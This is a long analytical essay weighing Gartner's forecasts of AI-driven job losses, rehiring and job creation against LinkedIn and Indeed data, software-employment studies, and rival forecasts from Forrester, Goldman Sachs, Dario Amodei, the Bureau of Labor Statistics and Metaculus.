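In October 2026, Gartner predicted that by 2029 employers will rehire 30 per cent of the employees they replaced with AI unless they overhaul their workforce planning, but it did not define an overhaul. In its July 2026 survey of 297 chief human resources officers, only 19 per cent of organisations had planning that effectively helped leaders understand how work was changing and account for AI. If the other 81 per cent need an overhaul, the prediction already applies to most employers. The exception still makes the prediction hard to disprove, because Gartner could attribute a low rate of rehiring to improved planning.

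IT-Online's *A third of employees laid off due to AI* (2026) reported a September version of the prediction without the condition, and said that 30 per cent of the employees "will need to be rehired". The October version is a stronger claim because it predicts that the hiring will happen. A company can need people and still not hire them, if it lacks the money or settles for worse service.

Gartner's reasons are plausible. Companies that dismiss experienced staff lose unwritten knowledge and have fewer candidates for senior posts. Replacements may be expensive because the labour force is growing slowly or shrinking in much of the world. Caitlyn McDonough, an analyst in Gartner's HR practice, says many organisations decide how many people to lay off before they find out what the remaining work requires. Gartner also notes that AI costs are rising and that companies are concentrating their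 AI spending on the areas most important to their strategy. Employers may want people again for work where AI is no longer worth its price.

The best-known reversals were in customer service. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 jobs because an AI voice bot was handling calls. It reversed the decision the next month and apologised, after the staff's union argued that call volumes were rising. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Its total workforce still kept shrinking, largely because it did not replace people who left.

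These cases show that companies can misjudge what AI can do, but they are weak evidence for a 30 per cent rate. The Australian bank changed its mind almost immediately. Klarna hired new people, and it's unclear whether Gartner would count them. Gartner's prediction is about "employees", which suggests the same people returning, but the September version mentions recruitment, training and onboarding costs, which employers mostly pay for newcomers. If a company dismisses 100 people and later hires 30 others for the same work, the net loss is 70 jobs, but none of the original 100 has been rehired.

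The Australian and Swedish reversals both concern AI from 2024 and 2025. Better systems could make such mistakes rarer, or lead companies to make larger ones. Even if Gartner is right, employers will not rehire the other 70 per cent by 2029. Employers also rehire some staff after ordinary layoffs, so a 30 per cent rehiring rate would be evidence of regret about AI only if it were higher than the usual rate.

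### Is 2.2 million a plausible number?

At Gartner's worldwide rate of one job in a thousand, AI would eliminate about 159,000 of the roughly 159 million payroll jobs in the United States in 2026. As a rough check, Challenger's count of 142,393 US cuts in eleven months would come to about 155,000 over a full year.

Both figures are too uncertain for their close match to mean much. AI washing and plans that run to 2030 inflate Challenger's figure as a measure of jobs lost in 2026, but it also misses small batches of layoffs and cuts by employers who avoid mentioning AI. The United States is probably not typical of the world, since its companies were among the first to adopt AI on a large scale. If American employers cut jobs at twice the rate of employers elsewhere, Gartner's total would imply about 300,000 losses in the United States, nearly double Challenger's figure.

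Gartner's own estimate of AI washing implies a much lower total. If only 21 per cent of the American cuts were really due to AI, and the rest of the world lost jobs at the same rate, the total for 2026 would be about 450,000, a fifth of Gartner's estimate. For the total to reach 2.2 million, employers would have to be quietly eliminating several jobs for each one they announce. That is possible, because many companies shrink through attrition, but Gartner has not published evidence for it.

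The economy-wide studies aren't precise enough to show whether AI has eliminated 450,000 jobs or 2.2 million. The margin of error on a single month's change in the US unemployment rate is about 0.2 percentage points, or some 340,000 people. That is more than twice the loss that Gartner's rate implies for the whole year. Researchers can detect smaller effects by combining many months, but they then have to separate the effect of AI from those of interest rates, trade policy and other changes. The studies are more useful for ruling out a very large loss. Ten times Gartner's estimate would be 1 per cent of the workforce, which is about the smallest average effect on pay or hours that the Danish researchers could rule out. The losses in the most exposed occupations would probably have been much larger than 1 per cent, and hard to miss.

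Gartner's estimate that AI eliminated 2.2 million jobs in 2026 is plausible, but its forecast depends on that number being close to correct. Gartner also estimates that AI created 1.6 million jobs that year, for a net loss of 600,000. If AI instead eliminated 1.5 million jobs, which existing data could not distinguish from 2.2 million, then it was already creating more jobs than it eliminated in 2026, two years before Gartner expects this to happen.

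## How many jobs has AI created so far?

Taken at face value, the published counts of AI-related work add up to about 1.25 million new jobs a year worldwide, not far below the 1.6 million that Gartner estimates AI created in 2026. But the counts include casual work, old jobs with new titles, and data-centre jobs that would exist without AI. They also leave out the jobs AI creates indirectly, which nobody has counted.

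Most of the figures come from LinkedIn, which can see the job titles that its more than 1.3 billion members add to their profiles. LinkedIn has an interest in showing that AI creates jobs, because its owner, Microsoft, sells AI and builds data centres.

### People who build AI

LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026) reports 1.3 million new AI jobs worldwide between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 774,000 (59 per cent) are for data annotators, who label or rate the examples that AI learns from. An annotator might outline the pedestrians in a photograph or choose the better of two chatbot answers.

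LinkedIn describes the 1.3 million as "highly skilled jobs" in roles that did not exist five years ago. Some annotators are doctors or lawyers who check expert answers. But researchers were already paying thousands of people online to label photographs in the late 2000s. Much annotation work is also freelance and paid by the task, so someone who does it for five hours a week on top of a regular job could count the same as someone who does it full-time. LinkedIn also calls the 1.3 million "new jobs" in its chart but "job opportunities" in its text, so it is unclear whether all of them have been filled.

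The companies that train large models employ few people. In LinkedIn's sample, they had 2,400 employees each on average after growing by 92 per cent in a year, so the average gain was about 1,150. Even a hundred such companies would have added only 115,000 jobs. About 28 per cent of their staff work in AI engineering, and the rest do other work, such as sales and accounting.

### People who put AI to work in other companies

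The other 530,000 or so jobs in LinkedIn's total belong to AI engineers, heads of AI, AI forensic analysts and forward-deployed engineers. Forensic analysts help keep AI systems accountable. Forward-deployed engineers work with a customer to fit AI into its business. LinkedIn doesn't separate engineers who build AI at a technology company from those who install it at a bank, so this group overlaps with the builders.

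Sue Duke, LinkedIn's head of global public policy, told Fortune (2026) that such jobs were a "standout" bright spot in a sluggish labour market. Since 2023 the number of AI engineers has risen 13-fold and the number of forward-deployed engineers 42-fold. But both titles were rare to begin with, so even these growth rates can mean few new jobs. If 100 people held a title in 2023, for example, 42-fold growth would bring the total to 4,200.

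Some of the growth is probably relabelling of existing jobs. LinkedIn's separate ranking of the fastest-growing jobs draws on changes to members' profiles, which, according to Social Media Today, include updated information as well as new appointments. If a software engineer changes her title to "AI engineer" but keeps the same job, the change could therefore look like a new job. LinkedIn doesn't say whether its 1.3 million figure excludes such cases.

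Counts of job advertisements that mention AI have a similar problem, because they include jobs that AI has transformed rather than created. A company advertising for an accountant who can use a chatbot, for example, would have needed an accountant anyway. In April 2026, 5.4 per cent of all American postings on the job site Indeed mentioned AI, according to a summary of Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Snapshot* (2026). LinkedIn found that American jobs requiring AI literacy rose 70 per cent in a year, but much of that rise also came from transformed jobs.

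### Data centres

LinkedIn estimates that data centres created more than 600,000 net new jobs worldwide in the year before its January 2026 report. The World Economic Forum (2026) repeated the number but described the jobs as "AI-enabled". LinkedIn's figure isn't limited to AI-related jobs, and data centres also store email, stream films and run banks' computer systems, so part of the growth would have happened without AI.

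The figure also includes jobs outside the data centres. Data-centre technicians made up 12 per cent of hires and data-centre engineers 9 per cent, but the ten most common roles also include data specialists and software engineers, who may never work on site.

LinkedIn's other data make 600,000 look high. LinkedIn names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the top creators of data-centre jobs, but the average Big Tech company in its sample added only about 9,500 employees of any kind in a year. If those three had each added five times as many, and all of them worked on data centres, they would account for fewer than 150,000 jobs. Smaller operators, contractors and suppliers would have to account for the rest, and some of their workers may simply have moved from a company's own server room to a cloud provider's.

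None of the ten most common roles is in construction, so most of the jobs LinkedIn counted are probably lasting ones. Nobody seems to have published a comparable worldwide count of the people who build data centres or the power plants and lines that supply them.

Construction jobs need to be counted separately because they are temporary. Suppose 1,500 people spend two years building a data centre that 100 people will then run. When it opens, there are 1,400 fewer jobs, unless the company starts another site. Construction employment depends on how fast companies are building, so a steady pace adds no construction jobs and a slowdown reduces them. A construction boom could bring forward the year when AI creates more jobs than it eliminates, and a later slump could push losses above gains again. Gartner has not said publicly how it counts these jobs.

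Many of the builders would also have had work elsewhere. An electrician who leaves a housing project for a data centre adds nothing to total employment unless someone replaces her. Worldwide, LinkedIn found that hiring in construction was 7 per cent lower in October 2025 than in October 2019, and in utilities, which include power companies, it was 9 per cent lower. Both did better than most industries, so the boom may have helped. But it was not large enough to bring hiring back to its old level. (LinkedIn is a weak guide here, because manual workers use it less than office workers do.)

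### Has software already passed the crossover?

AI can also create jobs in existing occupations by making their output cheaper, so that customers buy more of it. Software is the best test of this because programmers were among the first to use AI heavily. Gartner's Helen Poitevin told Martins that software and services already create more jobs than they eliminate.

The number of software developers in the United States reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, more than 400,000 higher than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026). Bessen calculates that output per developer grew by 6 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9 per cent a year over the previous two decades. But total software output grew faster, by about 9.3 per cent a year, so companies needed more developers even though each one produced more.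 Bessen calls the evidence for faster productivity growth preliminary because it covers only three years.

Computer programmers, who mostly write code to other people's designs, have done worse. Their numbers fell 9 per cent, from 121,200 in 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Computer Programmers*) to 110,800 in 2025. This has little effect on the total, because the Bureau counted 1.7 million developers in 2025, more than 15 for every programmer. The decline also began long before modern AI. Fortune (2025) reported that programming jobs peaked at more than 700,000 in the dot-com boom of the early 2000s and had since fallen by about half.

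Even the direction of the latest change is uncertain. *Employed full time*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, draws on a household survey and shows the number of full-time programmers rising from 325,000 in 2024 to 352,000 in 2025. People describe their own jobs in that survey, and evidently far more call themselves programmers than official statisticians classify that way. A similar difference probably explains why Bessen's total for developers is so much higher than the Bureau's.

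The United States has no official count of AI engineers because the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not have a separate category for them. It counts them as software developers, data scientists or computer researchers.

Job postings are more up to date. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that American postings for software developers rose by almost 15 per cent between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7 per cent. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software. If such agents were quickly replacing developers, postings for them should have fallen. Software developers' share of postings also rose in most of the other large economies that Indeed studied, though not in Germany or France.

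The recovery started from a very low point. In June 2026 software postings were still 27.5 per cent below their February 2020 level, and they would have to rise by another 38 per cent to return to it. Postings measure how many people companies want to hire, not how many they employ. A company that loses ten developers and advertises for ten replacements has created no jobs.

AI seems to be involved in the recovery in software postings, at least in how employers describe the jobs. According to Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, more than 47 per cent of software postings mentioned AI in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Indeed Hiring Lab attributes 37 per cent of the increase in postings between May 2025 and May 2026 to jobs with AI in the title and 71 per cent to senior jobs, with some jobs in both groups. Relabelling existing roles as AI jobs could inflate the 37 per cent, but not the total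 number of postings.

### Would the developers have been hired anyway?

Software jobs can grow for reasons other than AI. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, is the best attempt to isolate AI's effect on that growth, and it suggests that AI has slowed it. The paper covers all occupations in which programming is an important skill, about 3.7 per cent of American employment. The number of these "coders" grew by about 4.9 per cent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 per cent afterwards.

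Some of the slowdown could have come from trouble in the industries where coders work. To allow for this, Crane and Soto built a counterfactual in which coders keep a constant share of the jobs in each industry. If employment in banking grows by 2 per cent, so does the number of coders in banks. Actual coder employment fell behind this counterfactual after ChatGPT appeared. With the industry effects removed, coder employment was growing about 3 per cent a year more slowly than before.

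For a group of nearly six million people, a shortfall of 3 per cent a year adds up to roughly half a million missing jobs by early 2026. Few of these would be layoffs, so Gartner might count some as deferred and leave out the rest. AI could therefore still count as creating more software jobs than it eliminates under Gartner's method.

Crane and Soto's result does not prove that AI is responsible. ChatGPT appeared just as interest rates were rising and the pandemic's hiring boom was ending. Their method removes the effects of these changes only if the changes affected all jobs in an industry equally, but a bank that is short of money may well cancel software projects before it closes branches. Job postings in occupations exposed to AI also began to fall before ChatGPT's release, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

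The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Growth of 1 per cent a year would have added a little under 200,000 coders since late 2022, but Bessen counts more than 400,000 additional developers, who are only one type of coder. For both figures to hold, other coding occupations, such as programmers and database administrators, must have shrunk by about 200,000 in total. This estimate is rough because the studies adjust the survey data differently, but it suggests that up to half of the growth in developers came from people who changed occupation or just job title.

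AI may also have caused little of the remaining growth. If the number of developers had kept growing at 4.9 per cent a year, the normal rate for coders before ChatGPT, it would have reached almost 2.5 million by February 2026. Bessen himself argues that demand for software has outgrown productivity for decades, through many earlier improvements in programmers' tools. This is a good reason to expect that AI won't destroy developers' jobs, but it makes it harder to credit AI with creating them.

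In industries where coders make up more than a tenth of the workforce, their numbers had been growing by about 6 per cent a year but have been roughly flat since late 2022. In other industries, they kept growing. Poitevin's claim is about the software and services industry, so developers hired by banks or hospitals add to Bessen's total but don't support her claim.

Israel is a useful comparison because technology is a large part of its economy. High-tech employment there grew 2.3 per cent to 405,000 in 2025, and vacancies increased. But unemployment among software developers rose to 3.5 per cent, according to CTech's *Software developers face rising unemployment as Israel’s tech sector evolves*. Poitevin's claim could be true of an industry like this even if many of its developers struggle to find work.

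### Why are gains harder to attribute than losses?

Companies usually have to notify the authorities when they lay off hundreds of people, and journalists ask them why. They don't file a notice when they hire, and their own managers may not know how much AI contributed to the hiring.

Indirect gains are even harder to trace. Suppose a dental practice uses AI to handle its bookings and insurance forms, and cuts its prices. Its patients spend the savings on gym memberships, and a gym hires another trainer. AI helped create that job, but neither the gym's owner nor the trainer could know that. A job loss at the practice would be easier to trace, because the staff would know why a receptionist had been dismissed.

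Economists can't easily solve this by comparing occupations. The trainer's occupation has little exposure to AI, so the new job would count as part of the baseline in a study that compares exposed occupations with unexposed ones. The study could then make AI look worse for employment than it is. Crane and Soto acknowledge that they can't measure gains of this kind, in which higher productivity raises demand for all workers.

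### How do the counts compare with Gartner's 1.6 million?

LinkedIn's AI job titles cover two years, so the table divides them by two.

| Kind of work | New jobs a year, worldwide | Main problem with the count |
|---|---|---|
| Data annotation | 390,000 | Much of it is freelance or part-time |
| AI engineers, heads of AI, forward-deployed engineers and forensic analysts | 265,000 | Some people only changed title |
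| Data centres | 600,000 | Not all are due to AI, and some workers moved from similar jobs |
| Construction and power supply | No count | Most construction jobs are temporary |
| Extra demand for existing occupations | No count | Nobody can observe the counterfactual |
| Total counted | 1,255,000 | |

These figures mostly describe 2024 and 2025, while Gartner's estimate is for 2026. LinkedIn's figures also include India, one of the five countries that account for most of the data-centre hires it counts, but Открытые системы reported that Gartner leaves India out.

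A stricter count gives a much lower total of about 670,000 jobs. It assumes that half the annotation jobs amount to real employment, a third of the other AI jobs are existing jobs with new labels, and half the data-centre jobs are due to AI. These fractions are guesses, but none is extreme. To reach Gartner's estimate, AI would then need to have created more than 900,000 jobs indirectly.

Gartner seems to expect most of the new jobs to come from industries where nobody is counting them. Its forecast for 2030 attributes 60 per cent of the jobs created by AI to asset-intensive industries such as manufacturing, and only 18 per cent to technology. If Gibson's figure of 1.6 million for 2026 divides in the same way, AI created about 960,000 jobs in asset-intensive industries that year. Some of these could be in data centres, depending on how Gartner classifies them, but there is little public evidence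 for the rest.

In January 2026, LinkedIn wrote that AI was already creating more jobs than it was replacing, though it gave no count of the jobs replaced. Gartner, by contrast, estimates a net loss of 600,000 jobs for the year that followed. LinkedIn's count of new data-centre jobs is about the same size, so whether AI was already creating more jobs than it eliminated by 2026 could depend on how many of those data-centre jobs one credits to AI.

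## What do other forecasters expect?

Forrester, one of Gartner's competitors, expects AI and other automation to eliminate 10.4 million jobs in the United States by 2030. Gartner expects AI to eliminate fewer jobs worldwide, 8.9 million, a figure that apparently excludes China and India. Other forecasts range from a net gain of 78 million jobs to an American unemployment rate of 20 per cent. Much of the spread comes from forecasters counting different things, but they also disagree about how quickly AI will change the economy.

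### Forecasts that include every cause

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* forecasts 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced ones by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. The Forum asked more than 1,000 companies, with over 14 million employees between them, which roles they expected to grow or shrink. It then combined the answers with employment data from the International Labour Organization. The Forum puts the net gain at 7 per cent of today's formal jobs. That implies a total of about 1.2 billion jobs, which excludes the informal work done by more than half of the world's workers.

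The World Economic Forum reported an expected net gain of 78 million jobs, far more than Gartner's 1.7 million, but most of that gain has nothing to do with AI. The employers it surveyed also expected the green transition and demographic change to add jobs, and economic uncertainty to remove them. They attributed only 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the lost ones to AI and information processing, close to Gartner's 10.6 million and 8.9 million. The match may be partly coincidence, since the two forecasts cover different workforces and the employers answered before AI agents could do much office work. Employers are also poor judges of how many jobs will exist at companies that haven't been founded yet.

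Large companies fund the Forum, and it campaigns for retraining. Like Gartner, it has an interest in forecasting great upheaval with a good outcome.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which unlike Gartner doesn't sell advice, projects that American employment will grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035 (*Employment Projections*, 2026). That is a rise of 3.5 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent over the previous decade. The Bureau doesn't publish a separate total for AI, but it expects demand for AI to help professional, scientific and technical services add 926,700 jobs, and automation, some of it using AI, to help remove 752,100 office and administrative jobs. It expects the largest gain, more than 2.2 million jobs in health care and social assistance, to come mainly from ageing and chronic illness.

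The Bureau of Labor Statistics generally adjusts its projections for new technology only when it has convincing evidence of a lasting change. This protects the projections from hype, but they will lag if AI spreads unusually fast. The Bureau calls AI's possible effects on employment "highly uncertain" in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*.

### Forecasts of American jobs lost to AI

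Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* compares the 10.4 million job losses it forecasts with the 8.7 million jobs that the United States lost in the Great Recession. Forrester attributes about half of the forecast losses, 5.17 million, to generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Channel Dive, a trade journal, reports that Forrester's 2023 forecast for generative AI was 2.4 million. Forrester raised it partly because of AI agents.

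The forecast covers losses only, so it does not imply that total employment will fall. Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* argues that AI can't replace people on a large scale unless productivity growth speeds up considerably, and forecasts that AI will augment 20 per cent of jobs. Forrester also cites an old prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has since increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent. Like Gartner, Forrester sells advice to companies that are adopting AI, and it warns them against automating too much.

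Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, expects AI to displace up to 9 per cent of American workers, or about 15 million people, over ten years. Its economist Joseph Briggs bases this on a forecast that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 per cent. In the past, each 1 per cent rise in productivity from new technology raised the rate of job destruction by about half a percentage point over the next two years, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* (2026). A ratio of exactly half a point would give 7.5 per cent rather than 9, so Briggs must be using one closer to 0.6.

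Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs and a colleague had estimated 6 to 7 per cent in August 2025, from the same 15 per cent rise in productivity. So Goldman raised its forecast because it now expects more job losses for a given gain in productivity, not because it expects AI to raise productivity more. The newer method apparently also counts people who lose a job without becoming unemployed.

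Most displaced workers would find other work. In a June 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast, Briggs said that American employers create about 30 million jobs a year and eliminate 29 million. Creating jobs 5 per cent faster would add 1.5 million a year, or 15 million over a decade, enough for everyone AI displaces. Briggs is confident that this will happen eventually, but not that it will happen in time to prevent temporary losses. According to his October note, slower hiring could lower employment by another 3 per cent, a loss that resembles Gartner's deferred jobs.

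Goldman and Gartner seem to agree about how many American jobs AI is eliminating now, but not about how many it will eliminate later. Goldman's Briggs estimated in June that AI was reducing American job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 a month, mainly in fields such as technology, management consulting and graphic design. That is 120,000 to 180,000 a year, and Gartner's worldwide rate of loss would imply about 159,000 for the United States in 2026. The comparison is loose, because Briggs's figure is a net effect and Gartner's is gross. Goldman expects AI to displace an average of 1.5 million Americans a year over the decade, roughly ten times the current number, whereas Gartner's totals appear to imply that losses will fall.

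Goldman has a financial interest in AI's success because it raises money for technology companies and sells research to their investors. Its job-loss estimate depends directly on the productivity gain those investors hope for.

### Dario Amodei's warning

The best-known pessimist is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Those deadlines run from May 2026, when American unemployment was still a little above 4 per cent, to May 2030.

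Amodei set out his views at greater length in a January 2026 essay, described in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and expected it to displace less skilled work first and then more skilled work (Fortune, 2026). This is a serious objection to forecasts based on history, because a displaced clerk who retrains as a paralegal may find that AI already does that work too. Goldman's ratio between productivity and job loss is based on narrower technologies, so it may be much too low for AI.

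Amodei changed his emphasis during 2026. In May, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he was "changing the narrative". The article was about the Jevons paradox, the tendency of people to use much more of something when it becomes cheaper. Two months later, Fortune described a "sharp tension" between his warnings and the work of Anthropic's own economist Peter McCrory, who had found little effect on unemployment so far. The two positions are compatible because Amodei was predicting future effects, which McCrory's work does not measure. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, has predicted that "whole classes of jobs" will vanish while society becomes far richer.

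Amodei's warning promotes Anthropic's products by making them sound powerful. But it may also frighten customers' staff and invite regulation, so he doesn't clearly benefit commercially from exaggerating.

Unemployment could reach Amodei's lower figure of 10 per cent without AI displacing more people than Goldman expects, if it displaced them much faster. If AI displaces 15 million Americans over ten years and each needs six months to find another job, about 750,000 of them are out of work at any time, which adds less than half a percentage point to the unemployment rate. If the same 15 million lose their jobs within two years, during a recession, and each needs a year to find work, 7.5 million are unemployed at once. That adds about 4.4 points and takes the rate from 4.1 to 8.5 per cent. The recession's ordinary layoffs could easily push it past 10.

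### Economists and trained forecasters

Individual predictions like these are hard to compare, so for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They asked about labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 per cent in the United States at the start of 2025.

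The median economist expected labour force participation of 61 per cent in 2030 and 58.3 per cent in 2050, with ageing responsible for much of the decline. Each participant also made forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance. If it happened, they expected participation of about 59 per cent in 2030 and 55 per cent in 2050. Karger and colleagues compare the forecasts for the rapid and slow scenarios and attribute a loss of about 10 million jobs by 2050 to AI.

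In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists forecast 6 per cent unemployment if AI progresses rapidly, which is far milder than Amodei's warning. The AI experts, about half of whom worked in the industry, were hardly more pessimistic. Their median forecast for labour force participation in 2030 was 61.1 per cent, or 60 per cent with rapid progress. But economists also saw a one-in-ten chance that rapid progress would push participation down to 45.5 per cent or less by 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

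Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed mainly because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Even if they all agreed on what AI will be able to do in 2030, most of their disagreement about the long-run economy would remain.

Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, though reweighting the economists to match those invited made little difference. The survey also ended in February 2026, and AI has improved a great deal since then. In the survey's slow scenario for 2030, AI completes half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and AI agents already often finish tasks of that length. The economists, who gave this scenario a 39 per cent chance, would probably give it less now. This might not change their job forecasts much, since they expected participation in 2030 to be only about two percentage points lower in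 the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Open Philanthropy, which has long been concerned about the dangers of AI, funded the study.

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is more up to date because participants on the forecasting website can revise their predictions at any time. On 5 December 2026 their median forecast was that American employment would be the same in 2027 as in 2025, 0.9 per cent lower in 2030 and 2.2 per cent lower in 2035. The middle half of the combined forecast for 2030 runs from a fall of 6.2 per cent to a rise of 3.2 per cent, so the forecasters are far from certain that employment will fall.

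Metaculus also asked what would happen if AI stopped improving on standard tests. In that case the median for 2030 is a rise of 0.9 per cent. The difference from the main forecast, 1.8 percentage points or about 3 million jobs, is a rough measure of how much the forecasters expect further progress in AI to reduce employment. Only 36 people answered this question, and only 42 answered the main one.

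Metaculus's forecasters disagree with Gartner most sharply about technology, the industry that supplies nearly all of Gartner's net gain. Their median forecast is that the number of software developers will fall by 6.7 per cent between 2025 and 2030, while Gartner's figures imply that AI will enlarge the technology workforce by about 7 per cent. An industry can grow while one of its occupations shrinks, but developers are a large part of the technology workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is closer to Gartner and expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7.3 per cent by 2035. Metaculus sells forecasting services. It built the hub for its jobs forecasts with two charities, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation, to help people plan for changes that official projections may miss.

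Daron Acemoglu, whose model of automation and new tasks fits the history of American wages, expects a net loss too. He told Goldman Sachs that AI would cause "limited, but net job losses" of less than 2 to 4 per cent within five years. He expects larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers instead of AI that makes them more useful.

### Exposure and actual loss

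Some of the most alarming numbers about AI and work are estimates of exposure, not forecasts of job loss. *Generative AI and jobs* (2025), from the International Labour Organization, estimates that one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Goldman estimated that AI could automate tasks that take up 25 per cent of working hours in the United States, but expected it to displace only 6 to 7 per cent of workers.

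High exposure to AI doesn't always mean heavy job losses. Teachers rank high on exposure, but forecasters at Metaculus expect their numbers to fall only slightly because parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers rank low because their work is physical, but the forecasters expect robots to replace more of them by 2035.

Neil Thompson, an economist at MIT, argues that AI's effect on employment and pay depends on which part of a job it takes over. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the streets. More people could then do the job, so pay fell and the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, leaving fewer proofreaders, who did harder work for better pay. Knowing only how exposed each job was to automation would not have been enough to predict these different outcomes.

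The main forecasts differ in almost every respect:

| Forecaster | Date | Region | Horizon | What is counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | January 2025 | World | 2030 | Formal jobs created and displaced, all causes | Employer survey and ILO data | Net gain of 78 million |
| ILO | May 2025 | World | None | Workers exposed to generative AI | Scoring of tasks | One in four |
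| Amodei | May 2025 | United States | 1–5 years | Entry-level office jobs; unemployment | Personal judgement | Half eliminated; 10–20% |
| Forrester | January 2026 | United States | 2030 | Jobs lost to AI and automation | Analysts' forecast | 10.4 million |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | March 2026 | United States | 2030 and 2050 | Labour force participation, all causes | Expert survey | 61% and 58.3% |
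| Acemoglu | June 2026 | United States | 5 years | Net jobs lost to AI | Personal judgement | Less than 2–4% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | August 2026 | United States | 2035 | Employment, all causes | Projection from trends | Gain of 5.9 million |
| Goldman Sachs | October 2026 | United States | About 10 years | Workers displaced by AI | Past ratio of job loss to productivity | Up to 9% |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | United States | 2030 and 2035 | Employment, all causes | Combined individual forecasts | Falls of 0.9% and 2.2% |

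### Gartner's forecast as a share of employment

The table below estimates AI's own effect, as a share of employment, from several of these forecasts. For the economists, it compares their overall forecast for 2030 with their forecast for slow progress, which is higher by half a percentage point of the adult population. For Metaculus, it uses the comparison with a halt in AI progress. Both methods somewhat understate the total effect, because even slow or stalled AI would eliminate some jobs.

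| Forecast | Period | Share of jobs eliminated | Net effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, world | By 2030 | 0.4% | +0.08% |
| World Economic Forum, AI and information processing only | 2025–2030 | About 0.8% | About +0.2% |
| Forrester, United States | By 2030 | 6.1%, of which generative AI 3.0% | Not published |
| Goldman Sachs, United States | About 10 years | Up to 9% | Temporary loss, then recovery |
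| Acemoglu, United States | 5 years | Not given | Loss of less than 2–4% |
| Economists, United States | By 2030 | Not given | −0.8% |
| Metaculus, United States | By 2030 | Not given | −1.8% |

Gartner expects AI to eliminate a far smaller share of jobs than the other forecasts made since 2025 do. Even in technology, the industry it expects to be hit hardest, it forecasts that AI will eliminate 1.8 per cent of jobs, less than a third of Forrester's rate for the whole American economy.

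Geography explains only part of the gap. Rich countries have more office work and adopt AI sooner, so the worldwide rate of job loss should be lower than the American one. But if Forrester is right that generative AI will eliminate 5.17 million American jobs, Gartner's total leaves fewer than 4 million losses among the other roughly 2 billion workers in its model. The American rate would then be about 16 times the rate elsewhere, which is hard to believe when Europe and Japan are using the same AI. Either one of the forecasts is badly wrong or Gartner counts far fewer kinds of loss, perhaps leaving out jobs that disappear when people resign.

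Gartner is also unusual in expecting a net gain so soon. Only the employers in the Forum's survey share that view, while the economists and forecasters who gave a figure for the United States expect a small loss there by 2030. Both groups could be right if the gains come mostly in other countries. But Gartner gives no national figures, and its net gain depends on the technology industry, much of which is American.

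### How quickly will companies change?

Thompson expects AI's abilities to grow much faster than its effect on jobs. He told Goldman Sachs that AI can take over a task only if it can do the task, has the necessary information and costs less than a person. A doctor's office could let AI check patients in, but the AI would also need access to private records to answer medical questions. Large businesses can afford to solve such problems, but small ones will take much longer.

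Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader version of this case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Many jobs contain both, so a company may have to redesign a job before it can use AI for the part it does well. The three are academic researchers with no AI product to sell, though Kapoor and Narayanan have argued since 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" and have a reputational stake in that view.

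Organisations that are slow to adopt AI don't necessarily protect their workers, because a faster competitor can take their customers. One forecaster at Metaculus expects new companies built around AI to displace established ones over several years. Jobs take time to disappear even when a technology makes an occupation obsolete. The number of people who process photographs fell by half between 2010 and 2015, well after digital cameras had replaced film. About 15 per cent of American workers used AI every day in May 2026, and the median forecast at Metaculus for 2030 is 52 per cent.

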